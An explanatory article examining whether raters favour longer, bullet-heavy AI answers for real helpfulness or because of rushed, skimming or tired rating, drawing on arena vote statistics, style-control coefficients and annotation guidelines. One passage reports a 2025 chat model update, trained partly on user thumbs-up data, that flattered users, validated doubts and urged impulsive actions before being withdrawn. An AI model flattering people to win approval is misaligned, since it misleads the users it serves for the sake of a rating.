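# Do raters prefer formatted and longer AI answers because they are more helpful, or because of how rating is done?

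## The question and the terms it turns on

Developers of AI chat systems learn what people want partly by showing raters two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Developers train new models on these choices, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Raters tend to pick the answer that is longer and has more bold text, headings and lists, and researchers disagree about why. The formatting and extra detail may help the person using the answer. Or the preference may come from how the rating is done, with raters short of time, skimming each answer and tired from a long shift.

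A *rater* is anyone, paid annotator or volunteer, whose comparison is used to train or evaluate a model. An *end user* is anyone who asks an AI system something for their own purposes, and the same person can also be a rater.

Suppose somebody asks how to get the limescale out of a kettle. One answer runs:

> Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it, and let it stand for an hour. Pour the liquid away and rinse the kettle. Then boil fresh water once and throw it out, to get rid of the taste.

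Another runs:

> **Descaling a kettle**
>
> - **Fill** the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water.
> - **Boil** it, and let it stand for an hour.
> - **Pour** the liquid away and **rinse** the kettle.
> - **Boil fresh water** once and throw it out, to get rid of the taste.

The two answers give the same facts in nearly the same words, but one uses bullets. A rater might vote for the bulleted answer because a person standing at the sink could find their place in it more easily. The rater may instead have had thirty more pairs to get through and found the bullets faster to check, or may have given the answer credit because the bullets suggested a careful writer. The vote would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show which reason led to it.

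The example changes only the *formatting*, meaning visible structure such as bold text, headings, lists and tables. *Length* means the number of words. A writer can add bullets without adding a fact, but a longer answer would probably include something new, such as that citric acid also works. A rater who votes for the longer answer might then be choosing it for that added fact.

### Where the comparisons come from

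Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the method that trains models on human choices. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce most of the comparisons used to train the popular models. A developer hires a data vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around half a million dollars. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, the rater talked with the model and then chose between two replies. So a paid rater who judges the answers may also write the questions, but does so as part of the job.

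The instructions and scales given to raters vary. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, describes asking raters to choose between two answers. The team picked this format mainly because it let them collect the widest range of prompts. Raters then marked how much better their choice was on a four-level scale, from significantly better to negligibly better or unsure. Other teams combine the choice and its strength in a single five-point or eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that training often uses only which answer was preferred. The Llama 2 team also needed fresh comparisons for each new version of the chat model, because a reward model (a model that predicts which answer a person would prefer) loses accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data.

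*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a recent example of the five-point kind. Its participants saw two answers side by side and chose the one they would prefer to receive, so they were standing in for end users. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their old choices. They favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but preferences that change in about a third of cases over three days could also be affected by the conditions of rating.

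Volunteers supply comparisons through an *arena*, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that its designers gave voters no marking scheme because it would be hard to hold so many different people to the same standard, and voters don't need a scheme to choose between two answers. Voters who can't decide may press "tie" or "both are bad". LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, doesn't pay for votes and tells visitors they need not vote if they are unsure. It also shares part of the data with model providers, so arena votes can be used to train models as well as to rank them on the leaderboard.

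Companies also collect comparisons from users of their chat products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trials in which a small share of ChatGPT's users try a candidate model before launch. The company looks at their side-by-side choices, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and how they use the product. For one update in April 2025, it also used the thumbs data as a reward in training.

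### From a vote to a score

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each comparison as a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner, with no field for the rater's reason. Developers can fit a reward model to many of these records, then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the comparisons.

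Reward models commonly rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns wins and losses into scores. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then:

P(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning. If the bulleted kettle answer wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the formula puts its score about 0.41 above the plain one's. If this happens across thousands of other questions, training pushes the chat model towards bullets, whatever the raters' reason for choosing them. Arena leaderboards use the same formula but give one score to each model instead of each answer, so a model whose answers win because of their layout rises in the ranking.

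Liu and colleagues then allow for raters who are not always careful. They name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels. In their model, a rater sometimes considers the pair properly and votes accordingly, and otherwise flips a coin. These coin flips can't create a preference for bullets, and only pull an existing preference, such as 60%, towards 50%.

Some real ratings look nearly random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Scores like these add noise to the data without biasing it towards any kind of answer.

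Carelessness alone, then, does not produce a preference for formatting. The careless rater has to be choosing by something, and the obvious candidate is how the answer looks. Let *q* be the share of votes that raters cast carefully, *p* the chance that a careful vote goes to the bullets, and *s* the chance that a careless one does:

share of votes for the bullets = *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Suppose raters choose between a bulleted answer and one without bullets. If three quarters of the votes are careful and split evenly, and 90% of the remaining, careless votes go to the bulleted answer, it gets 60% of the total. It would also get 60% if every rater were careful and six in ten found it easier to use. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence other than the vote count, either about how the raters worked or about what the answers did for the people who read them.

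### What "helpful" can mean

People call an answer "helpful" when a rater likes it, when an end user likes it, or when an end user understands more, remembers more or gets more done because of it. The third is the answer's *measured usefulness*. Much of the disagreement about formatting comes from switching between these meanings.

A rater's preference can also depend on what they take "helpful" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who judges by information should call the two kettle answers a tie, while one who judges by how easy an answer is to act on has some reason to pick the bullets. Asking both raters again a week later won't reveal this difference, because each applies their own reading consistently.

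How closely a rater resembles an end user depends on who is voting. An arena visitor who asks how to remove limescale from their own kettle is both. Someone who asks the same question only to compare two models doesn't need the answer, and may not read to the last step.

The gap between what end users like and what helps them is the best documented of these, though the evidence concerns plans more than layout. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions with step-by-step plans from language models. Before each question, participants saw two plans and picked the one they expected to help them more. The software then gave them one of the two at random, and the researchers measured accuracy and speed. Over 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts, the plan that most people preferred was the more useful one for 52% of the maths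 questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People generally did no better when they happened to get the plan they had picked.

That result is limited evidence about formatting. People chose between the plans before trying either, and the interface showed them one step at a time while they worked, so the layout of the whole plan had little chance to help or hinder them. The result does show that a user's sincere choice, made in advance, can be a poor guide to what will work.

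Users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 model update before its release liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and the model turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days and said that launching it had been the wrong decision. These users were judging answers to their own questions, so replacing paid raters with real users would not by itself close the gap between what people prefer and what helps them.

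### Time pressure, skimming, satisficing and fatigue

"Raters are rushed and tired" combines several claims. They can all be true of the same person at the same time, but each would show up differently in the data.

*Time pressure* means having less time than the task needs, because of a deadline, a time limit or pay per item. It can affect a rater who isn't tired, even on the first pair. If time pressure causes the preference for formatting, giving the same raters the same pairs with a longer time limit should weaken it.

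*Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) defines *skimming* as rapid, selective reading that leaves out words, paragraphs or pages. In the first experiment, students had only enough time to read half of a text of about 3,000 words. They sometimes skimmed the whole text and sometimes read one half straight through. Skimming improved their memory of the important ideas, but not of details or of what the text implied. A second experiment found no advantage for skimming over reading half of every paragraph. *Skim reading by satisficing*, the pair's later analysis of the eye movements from that experiment, concluded that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information.

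Those students were short of time, but people also skim when nobody is hurrying them. Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, reported that 79% of test users scanned any new page they came to and 16% read word by word. Nielsen (2008), in *How Little Do Users Read?*, estimated that visitors to an average web page have time to read at most 28% of its words. Raters might therefore skim even with a longer time limit. If end users also skim AI answers, a preference formed by skimming may accurately reflect what suits them. But someone who has just asked a question may read the reply more closely than a web page they landed on. Skimming should also matter more for longer answers, because a forty-word answer leaves little to skip.

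*Satisficing* means settling for the first acceptable judgement instead of working out the best one. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure as a cause, but a rater with plenty of time can also satisfice if a quick verdict pays as well as a careful one. Duggan and Payne use the word more narrowly, for a reader who stays with a paragraph until it stops yielding enough information and then jumps to the next. Here it refers to how a rater decides when to vote, rather than how a reader decides where to look. If satisficing explains the preference for longer, formatted answers, that preference should depend on what the job rewards and shrink when raters are penalised for careless votes.

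*Fatigue* is a decline in care or attention as a rater does more work. It should be weak at the start of a session and grow. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts that raters will favour emotionally validating answers more the longer they are exposed to the material. It adds that attributing such a pattern to the raters' state would require direct evidence from raters or controlled experiments. The analogous prediction for formatting is that bulleted answers should win more often late in a session than early.

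Tests of fatigue and satisficing in other kinds of labelling have had conflicting results. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examines about nine million image annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The quality of people's work barely changed over weeks or months. Accuracy in describing images, for instance, went from 97.9% at the start of a worker's time on the task to 96.6% at the end. The researchers also varied the standard for accepting work, and the looser standard should have tempted satisficers to do less. Workers kept to their usual quality, and those who fell short of a strict standard tended to leave. But these workers could stop whenever they liked and had two and a half hours for a four-minute task, so the study provides little evidence about time pressure.

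Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, reported a pattern closer to the popular picture of a tired rater. Three students labelled tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, among other labels. Agreement between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the three gave longer and longer runs of the same label. Speed did not explain the decline, because the students sped up early, while agreement held, and the steepest fall came after their pace had levelled off. Tiredness is only one possible explanation, since exams and deadlines also spread the later batches over more days, and agreement was much lower on tweets that the students had labelled more than a day apart. Falling agreement is also only a sign of noise, and connecting it with formatting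 would require evidence that the noise shifts ratings in favour of bulleted answers.

### Three explanations

One explanation for why raters prefer formatted and longer answers is that these answers help readers. Another is that raters are hurried or tired, in which case the preference would fade if they had more time and rest. A third is that readers infer quality from appearance, so even a rested rater with no deadline would take a well-organised look as a sign of a good answer.

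All three can be partly true. Bullets may help someone descale a kettle but not someone asking how to write to a grieving friend, and a tired rater may choose the bulleted answer in both cases. The relative importance of the three may also differ between formatting and length, since extra text can add information that formatting alone doesn't provide.

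## How much formatting and length raise an answer's chance of winning

Counting how often the longer or more formatted answer wins could overstate the effect of length and formatting, because strong models may also write long, structured answers and win votes for their knowledge. Researchers who study arena votes partly correct for this by adding terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, alongside each AI model's strength.

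### Style control

The Bradley–Terry formula has a compact form that makes extra terms easy to add. For a vote between answers from models A and B:

P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability.

*Style control* adds one term for each measured feature of the answers:

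P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + … + γₖ*z*ₖ)

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one of *k* features, such as length or the number of list items, and is positive when A's answer has more. Each γ (gamma) is that feature's coefficient. Fitting the formula finds the scores and coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature win more often than the two models' scores alone would predict. The meaning of the scores changes slightly, because *a* − *b* now describes a contest between answers that match in length and formatting.

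Coefficients are easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Adding γ*z* inside the formula multiplies A's odds by exp(γ*z*). If the coefficient for length is 0.238 and A's answer is one unit longer, A's odds are multiplied by exp(0.238), or about 1.27. Between equal models, the odds rise from 1 to 1.27, so A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 1.27 / 2.27, or about 56%. If A already had a 70% chance, its odds would rise from 2.33 to 2.96 and its chance to about 75%. In these cases, 27% higher odds raise the chance of winning by only five or six percentage points.

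The unit in all of these figures is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the pairs in a dataset typically differ. Its size depends on the dataset, which makes it harder to compare one site with another.

### Length leads on Chatbot Arena

The method comes from *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 analysis by LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini was doing surprisingly well on the leaderboard, and Anthropic's Claude models were doing worse than people's experience with them suggested. To find out how much of this came from the look of the answers, LMSYS added four features to the formula: length in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and the numbers of headings, bold elements and list items.

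For each feature, the group divided the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

A 20-token difference is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it makes a 40-token answer twice as long as a 20-token one. The formula gives −0.02 for 500 against 520 and −0.33 for 20 against 40. A final step rescales each feature by its standard deviation so that the coefficients can be compared.

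This formula works less well for formatting because, when only one answer has lists, the result doesn't depend on how many items they contain. The bulleted kettle answer has four list items and the plain one has none, so the formula gives (4 − 0) / (4 + 0) = 1, the highest value possible. Forty items against none would also give 1.

With all four features in the formula, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. In the group's next version, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the answer's emotional tone, as classified by a language model. The coefficients were similar, at 0.2381 for length, 0.0290 for headings, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold. By these figures, an answer one unit ahead in each of headings, lists and bold, but no longer than its rival, would win about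 51.6% of votes between equal models, while an answer one unit ahead in length alone would win 56%.

The formatting coefficients are this small only when the formula also includes length. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 analysis, using the same votes, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, and those for headings and bold were 0.044 and 0.056. Together, the three would then raise an answer's chance of winning to about 55%. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so without a term for length, the formatting coefficients include some of the association between length and winning. Leaving out formatting raised the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. This is decent evidence that length predicted Chatbot Arena votes better than formatting did, at least when formatting is measured this way.

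### Bold leads on Compar:IA

A French study suggests the opposite. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, opened to the public in October 2024. Visitors can continue the conversation with both models before voting. The site picked the two models at random for 72% of the decisive votes, and visitors chose the pair themselves for another 19%. Most of the remaining votes compared a large model with a small one.

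Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of these votes, excluding ties, across 116 models. Some conversations continued after the vote, so they reconstructed each answer as it stood when the visitor voted and measured only that text. They used the style-control formula above, with headings, lists, bold, emojis and code blocks as the features. They then added length and several measures of language, such as readability and vocabulary variety, for the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements.

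The table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning for a lead of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
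| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

Between equal models, 19% higher odds mean a 54.3% chance of winning, and 11% higher odds mean a 52.6% chance. These advantages are modest on any one vote, but they grow with the gap between answers. An answer two standard deviations ahead in bold text would have about 1.42 times the odds (1.19 × 1.19), or a 59% chance.

The estimated effect of each formatting feature shrinks when the others are included, because the same answers tend to have headings, lists and bold text. The estimate for lists falls almost to zero. Voters may still care about lists, but these votes give little sign of a preference for them beyond what the other features already predict. The estimate for bold text shrinks least, and it was similar when the researchers used only the randomly chosen pairs, at +12.4% in the full formula. They also tested combinations, such as whether bold works better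 under headings, but none had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

Varied vocabulary had the largest positive association with winning in the full formula, ahead of every measure of formatting or length. Each standard deviation increase in the variety of words within 50-word stretches was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. Voters have to read an answer to notice its range of words, whereas they can see bold text at a glance, so at least some of what wins votes is probably in the text itself. Zilinskas and colleagues don't call this better writing, because technical terms and topic-specific words would also raise the measure.

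### Where bold helps and where it doesn't

The estimated link between bold text and winning varied by type of task. The researchers sorted opening questions into types by French keywords, then fitted the formatting formula within each type. One standard deviation more bold went with 38.9% higher odds of winning in requests for advice, 34.7% in summaries, 28.1% in coding, 26.7% in explanations, 19.1% in requests for ideas and 15.1% in writing tasks. If voters simply liked the look of bold text, it might help about equally across tasks.

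In the 2,451 translation votes, bold was associated with 11.8% lower odds of winning, but the interval includes zero, so this doesn't establish that bold hurts. Bold also had no clear association with winning in mathematics or in requests for a list or table. Lists had a clear positive association only for explanations, with 14.4% higher odds. Code blocks helped in coding questions and hurt in writing tasks, which may be why they seemed to have almost no effect overall.

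This pattern could arise because voters like formatting where it is useful, or because they vote in a hurry. Bold can pick out the main points in advice, but extra emphasis may get in the way in a translation, which is supposed to reproduce a text. A hurried voter could also use bold phrases as a shortcut when skimming two pages of advice, but might still compare two translations line by line. The sorting of questions into types is also rough. Nobody has checked the keyword rules on this data, and about a third of the questions fell into "other".

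The direction of the association depended less on subject matter. Bold had a positive association in all 14 subjects reported in the study, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The intervals for three of the smaller subjects include zero, so the order of the subjects is not very reliable. The association with bold was much weaker in votes after several turns of conversation than in votes after one.

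### Votes inside users' own conversations

People who visit an arena have usually come to compare models, but Showdown, a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, collects votes from people while they are using a chat application. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an application in which registered users talk with whichever model they like. The application occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can skip before they see any answers. If they accept, they see one answer from the model they have been using and one from a different model, with both names hidden. They choose the left answer, the right one, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner, so their choice has a small effect on the rest of their chat.

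The company's version of style control includes the differences in number of tokens, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Markdown is the simple markup that chat applications turn into headings, bold text and lists. Because the formula counts all these elements together, the Showdown result can't separate the effect of bold text from that of lists, as the Compar:IA study tries to. The formula also has a term for any advantage the current model gets from already being in the conversation.

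Showdown users preferred longer answers and answers with richer formatting. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text through the interface Showdown used, and they tended to rank low. Adjusting for Markdown raised both models' scores and moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Because models were deliberately not told to use Markdown, these two may have lost votes as much for their default formatting as for their content.

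In Showdown, about 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer, and people who made fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of the total. Fatigue from long rating sessions therefore can't explain much of their preference for formatting. Hurry could still explain some of it, because the comparison interrupts a conversation that the user presumably wants to continue.

Oddly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, they are inferring quality from a cue that contains no information about the text. Scale AI also says that something outside the formula could explain the result. Such an unmeasured influence might also affect the results for formatting and length.

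### Why length leads in some results and bold in others

Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their percentages from Compar:IA are not numerically comparable with the earlier coefficients from Chatbot Arena, because the two analyses measure differences in formatting and length differently. Chatbot Arena's analysts divide the difference between two answers by their sum, while Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the plain difference. Suppose one pair of answers has two bold phrases against none, and another has thirty against ten. Chatbot Arena's formula gives 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, but the plain differences are 2 and 20, which makes the second gap the larger one. If voters respond to large amounts of bold, the plain difference will capture that better. The choice of measure also matters for length, because the plain difference counts 20 extra tokens the same in a one-line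 reply as in an essay.

The choice of other features matters at least as much. In the French data, length had the largest coefficient when the researchers included only formatting and length. It fell behind bold text only after they added the language measures. One of these is the share of different words in the whole answer, which drops as an answer gets longer because common words repeat. That measure and length carry much of the same information, so the formula divides their shared effect between them. If the study had stopped at formatting and length, its main finding would have been closer to Chatbot Arena's.

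Different sets of models can also produce different coefficients, even with the same formula. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point, and people compared the resulting models at a conference and online. The agents then spent three more days training their models, with the votes to learn from, and people compared the new versions in a second round. The researchers used Chatbot Arena's four features and normalisation in both rounds, so the coefficients below are on the same kind of scale.

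| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the first round, lists and bold both had larger coefficients than length. In the second, length had the largest coefficient by a wide margin, and the one for bold had fallen to about zero. The change in bold is weak evidence of a real difference, because the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes and the intervals for the two estimates overlap. The answers also changed between rounds, with one model's median length rising from 61 tokens to 508. The coefficient for lists was clearly positive in both rounds and at least seven times its value on Chatbot Arena, so different scaling can't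 fully explain why formatting looks weak on Chatbot Arena.

How often two answers differ in formatting varies widely between collections of human comparisons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for describing the "personality" of AI models, found that a difference in bold or italics was relevant to 60% of comparisons in general arena data, 31% in MultiPref, which combines votes from experts and non-experts, and 2% in PRISM, which focuses on questions about values. A standard deviation of bold would therefore be a very different amount in PRISM than in an arena, so a coefficient from one can't simply be applied to the other.

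LMArena (now Arena), which runs Chatbot Arena, built style control into its leaderboard code, and its text leaderboard has shown style-adjusted scores by default since May 2025. But according to an August 2025 entry in the company's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects on answers produced with web search. The company switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

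There is no single figure for how much formatting adds to an answer's chance of winning. Answers with more formatting usually win more often, and so do longer answers. Whether formatting or length matters more depends on the measure, the other features in the formula and the models being compared.

### Why none of these figures is causal

In all of these datasets, the models generated the formatting along with the answers, and answers with more content may also have more formatting. The +11.0% may therefore not be the effect of adding bold alone.

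Suppose that two models are equally strong overall, that each gives better-informed answers than the other on some subjects, and that both use more bold on their stronger subjects. Suppose also that voters ignore bold and always pick the better-informed answer. If that answer has more bold in 60 of 100 pairs, the answer with more bold wins 60 votes. The models' scores can't account for this, because each model has only one score for all its answers. The formula would attribute the extra wins to bold, even though removing the bold would not change any votes.

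This can easily happen with real answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Refusals are another likely case. A model that declines to answer usually does so in a sentence or two of plain text and probably loses to a model that answers, which makes length and formatting seem to help in general.

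Including model scores removes some of the effect of differences between models. When Zilinskas and colleagues took the scores out of the full formula, the figure for bold rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, so well over half of the raw association reflected which models tend to use bold. The blogger Andy Liu (2026) found a similar pattern for length in 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes. His analysis had no model scores, and the coefficient for word count was 76% smaller between models with similar win rates than in less even contests. These comparisons show how far differences between models can inflate a coefficient, but not how much of the remaining association comes from better answers.

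The formula could also understate how much formatting helps a good answer. If models add headings and bold that make weak answers look thorough, voters who recognise the weakness will lower the coefficient. On Compar:IA, a model's average formatting has a correlation of 0.60 with its unadjusted rating, but this does little to identify the cause. Good models may organise their answers well, or voters may have rewarded the formatting itself.

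For this reason, both LMSYS and the Compar:IA researchers call for randomised trials. A trial would show voters the same content with formatting added or removed at random, like the two kettle answers. The difference in wins would be an effect of formatting, though the votes alone would not show why the formatted version won.

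## The view that good formatting is part of a helpful answer

Some researchers and developers would see nothing to correct even if a trial showed that formatting alone wins votes. They would argue that people ask questions because they want to use the answers, so a layout that makes an answer easier to use makes it better. On this view, a rater who picks the bulleted kettle answer is judging well.

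### The reader's effort

Formatting can make the relevant part of an answer easier to find. The person with the kettle reads the instructions, boils the vinegar, waits an hour and comes back to check what to do next. With bullets, they can go straight to the third line instead of rereading a paragraph until they reach the part about pouring the liquid away. They may also be less likely to miss the final boil and end up with tea that tastes of vinegar.

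Formatting can also carry information. Numbering a list shows that the order matters. In a table comparing three phones, the position of each figure shows which phone and which feature it describes. In a paragraph, the writer would have to name the phone and feature for each figure, and the reader would have to piece the comparison together.

If this is right, training on raters' choices teaches models something useful, and style control removes part of what makes an answer good.

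The argument is much stronger for formatting than for length. Extra words give the reader more to search through, so they make an answer harder to use unless they contain something the reader needs. A defence of longer answers needs a different reason, such as completeness.

### Lambert's defence of style

Lambert argues in his textbook that "style is intertwined with what the information is". He is replying to early critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback, who dismissed it as "just style transfer", a superficial change to how models present information. He points out that a writer can produce a new bestseller by retelling familiar stories, as happened with the popular history *Sapiens*. He also counts users' enjoyment of a model as a benefit in itself.

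To show the effect of preference training, Lambert compares how two versions of Tülu 3, an open model, answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The first, trained only on example answers, wrote four plain paragraphs. The second was also trained on preferences. Its answer contains similar information, in Lambert's judgement, but is about twice as long and has bold labels, two numbered lists and a bulleted one. A reader looking for the method's drawbacks can jump to the label "Challenges" in the second answer, but has to read to the last paragraph of the first to find them.

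Lambert defends some long or heavily formatted answers, but he thinks developers have often taken both habits, which he calls "chattiness", too far. He writes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. He also quotes Alibaba's Qwen team, who found that preference training improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

Lambert's example of a good balance is Starling Beta, a model from March 2024 that climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena after preference training. Its answers grew longer, but he thinks the change helped the raters. His evidence is the climb itself, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that votes reflect helpfulness.

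### What users told interviewers

Some end users say that layout matters to them. For *Chatbots for News* (2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in India and the US who used chatbots at least once a week and followed current events. The participants shared their screens during hour-long video calls and described what they were doing.

CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* reports that most of the chatbot users it describes liked how chatbots arrange information. They mentioned short bullet points under clear headlines, bold text in the right places and plenty of white space, and one American called the result "really easy on the eyes". Layout appeared to matter to them as much as content. They were asking their own questions, not working through a batch of answer pairs, so tiredness from rating can't explain what they said.

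However, they were mostly comparing chatbots with news sites and search engines, and they were glad to avoid the advertisements, sidebars and paywalls. A plain paragraph would have let them avoid those too. Their praise is therefore weaker evidence that they would choose bullets over well-written prose, which is the choice a rater faces. The interviews also can't show how common the reaction is. CNTI's *About This Study* explains that a theme generally needed only three interviewees in one country to appear in the report.

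### Counting formatting as a consumer benefit

Economists often treat what people choose as evidence of what benefits them. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, applied this approach to Chatbot Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. In simplified form, his model gives each answer a value, or utility, for the person reading it:

*U* = *β* · *x* + *δ* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer's features, such as length, bold text and tone, and *β* is the weight this person gives each feature on this question. The general quality of the AI model is *δ*, and *ε* is chance. The person votes for the answer with the higher value, or for "both bad" if neither reaches a minimum. The main difference from style control is that *β* can vary between people and between questions.

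For a person with average tastes asking an average question, a table multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.23. Increasing bold text by one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 1.11, and increasing length by one standard deviation doubled them. The estimates for headings and unnumbered bullets were too small to distinguish from zero.

Whether a table helped an answer win depended on the task. Caoui's average estimates imply that adding a table to one of two otherwise equal answers raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 58% or 60% when people want information or practical guidance, but lowers it to about 47% in writing tasks. A table is more clearly useful for looking up facts or following instructions than for rewriting an email, so this pattern fits the view that voters reward formatting for its usefulness.

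Caoui then estimated how much consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, grew between July 2024 and July 2025. It rose by 38% if people choose the best model for every question, and by 54% if they stay with one company. To find out how much of this gain came from presentation, he recalculated it as if the 2025 models had their new abilities but wrote with the average tone, readability, length and formatting of 2024 answers. The gain was 39% to 42% smaller.

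A survey estimated that AI chat systems were worth $98 a month to the average US user in 2024. From that figure, Caoui values the whole gain at $37 to $53 a month, which would make the part due to presentation worth roughly $15 to $22. The conversion assumes that the dollar value rises by the same percentage as his utility score.

Formatting probably accounts for less of that sum than length does. The average answer in the data grew from 563 tokens to 995 between the two periods, while the number of bold passages rose from about 6 to 18 and the share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%. Multiplying each change by the average preference for it gives length a contribution more than twice that of all the formatting features combined. This check is rough because it ignores that people can choose models whose style they like. Caoui also warns that length may be a proxy for completeness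 and accuracy. In his draft he announces a version of the calculation that counts length as part of a model's intelligence, but he gives no results for it.

The study can't show that formatting helps people, because it counts whatever they vote for as a benefit. A table adds to the surplus whether voters choose it because it looks thorough or because it helped them pick a phone. Caoui adds that arena visitors include many researchers and engineers, who may notice differences in formatting that most people would miss.

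### When developers ask for formatting

Some developers don't wait for raters to show a preference for formatting. In 2024 the chip company NVIDIA released a set of comparisons made by raters from Scale AI, together with the instructions those raters followed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, list four qualities in order of priority:

1. following the instructions in the prompt
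2. correctness
3. formatting
4. clarity

When the prompt asks for no particular format, raters should prefer the answer with better formatting, meaning formatting that suits the answer, such as splitting a travel itinerary by day or adding a table where one makes sense. If the prompt asks for a table, providing one counts as following instructions. Clarity, which includes being easier to understand, ranks below formatting, which is odd if the point of formatting is to make an answer easier to understand.

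Raters also marked how much better the winning answer was, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They could choose "slightly better" for minor differences in formatting and "much better" for major differences in readability and formatting, the same mark they were supposed to give when only one answer was correct.

These marks affect training. In the method that worked best for Wang and colleagues, the reward model learns by reducing this quantity for each pair:

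−*m* · log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ is the score of the winning answer, *r*₂ is the score of the losing one, and *m* is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly raters preferred the winner. A pair that raters marked "much better" counts three times as much as one they marked "slightly better". The company used this reward model to train a chat model, so the chat model's tendency to format its answers came partly from a written policy.

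On length, by contrast, raters should penalise unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. In practice, formatting and length can be hard to separate. One worked example in the guidelines compares two explanations of photosynthesis, one with numbered stages and bullets and the other in three short paragraphs. The first wins in the sample verdict for its style and formatting, but also because it gives additional facts.

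The guidelines are good evidence that a major developer regards formatting as part of quality, but not that formatting helps readers, because Wang and colleagues report no test of that. The resulting labels also can't show that raters would prefer formatting without being instructed to. A rater who chose the bulleted kettle answer may have liked it, or may have remembered the third item in the guidelines. Arena votes are more informative on this question because voters have no such instructions.

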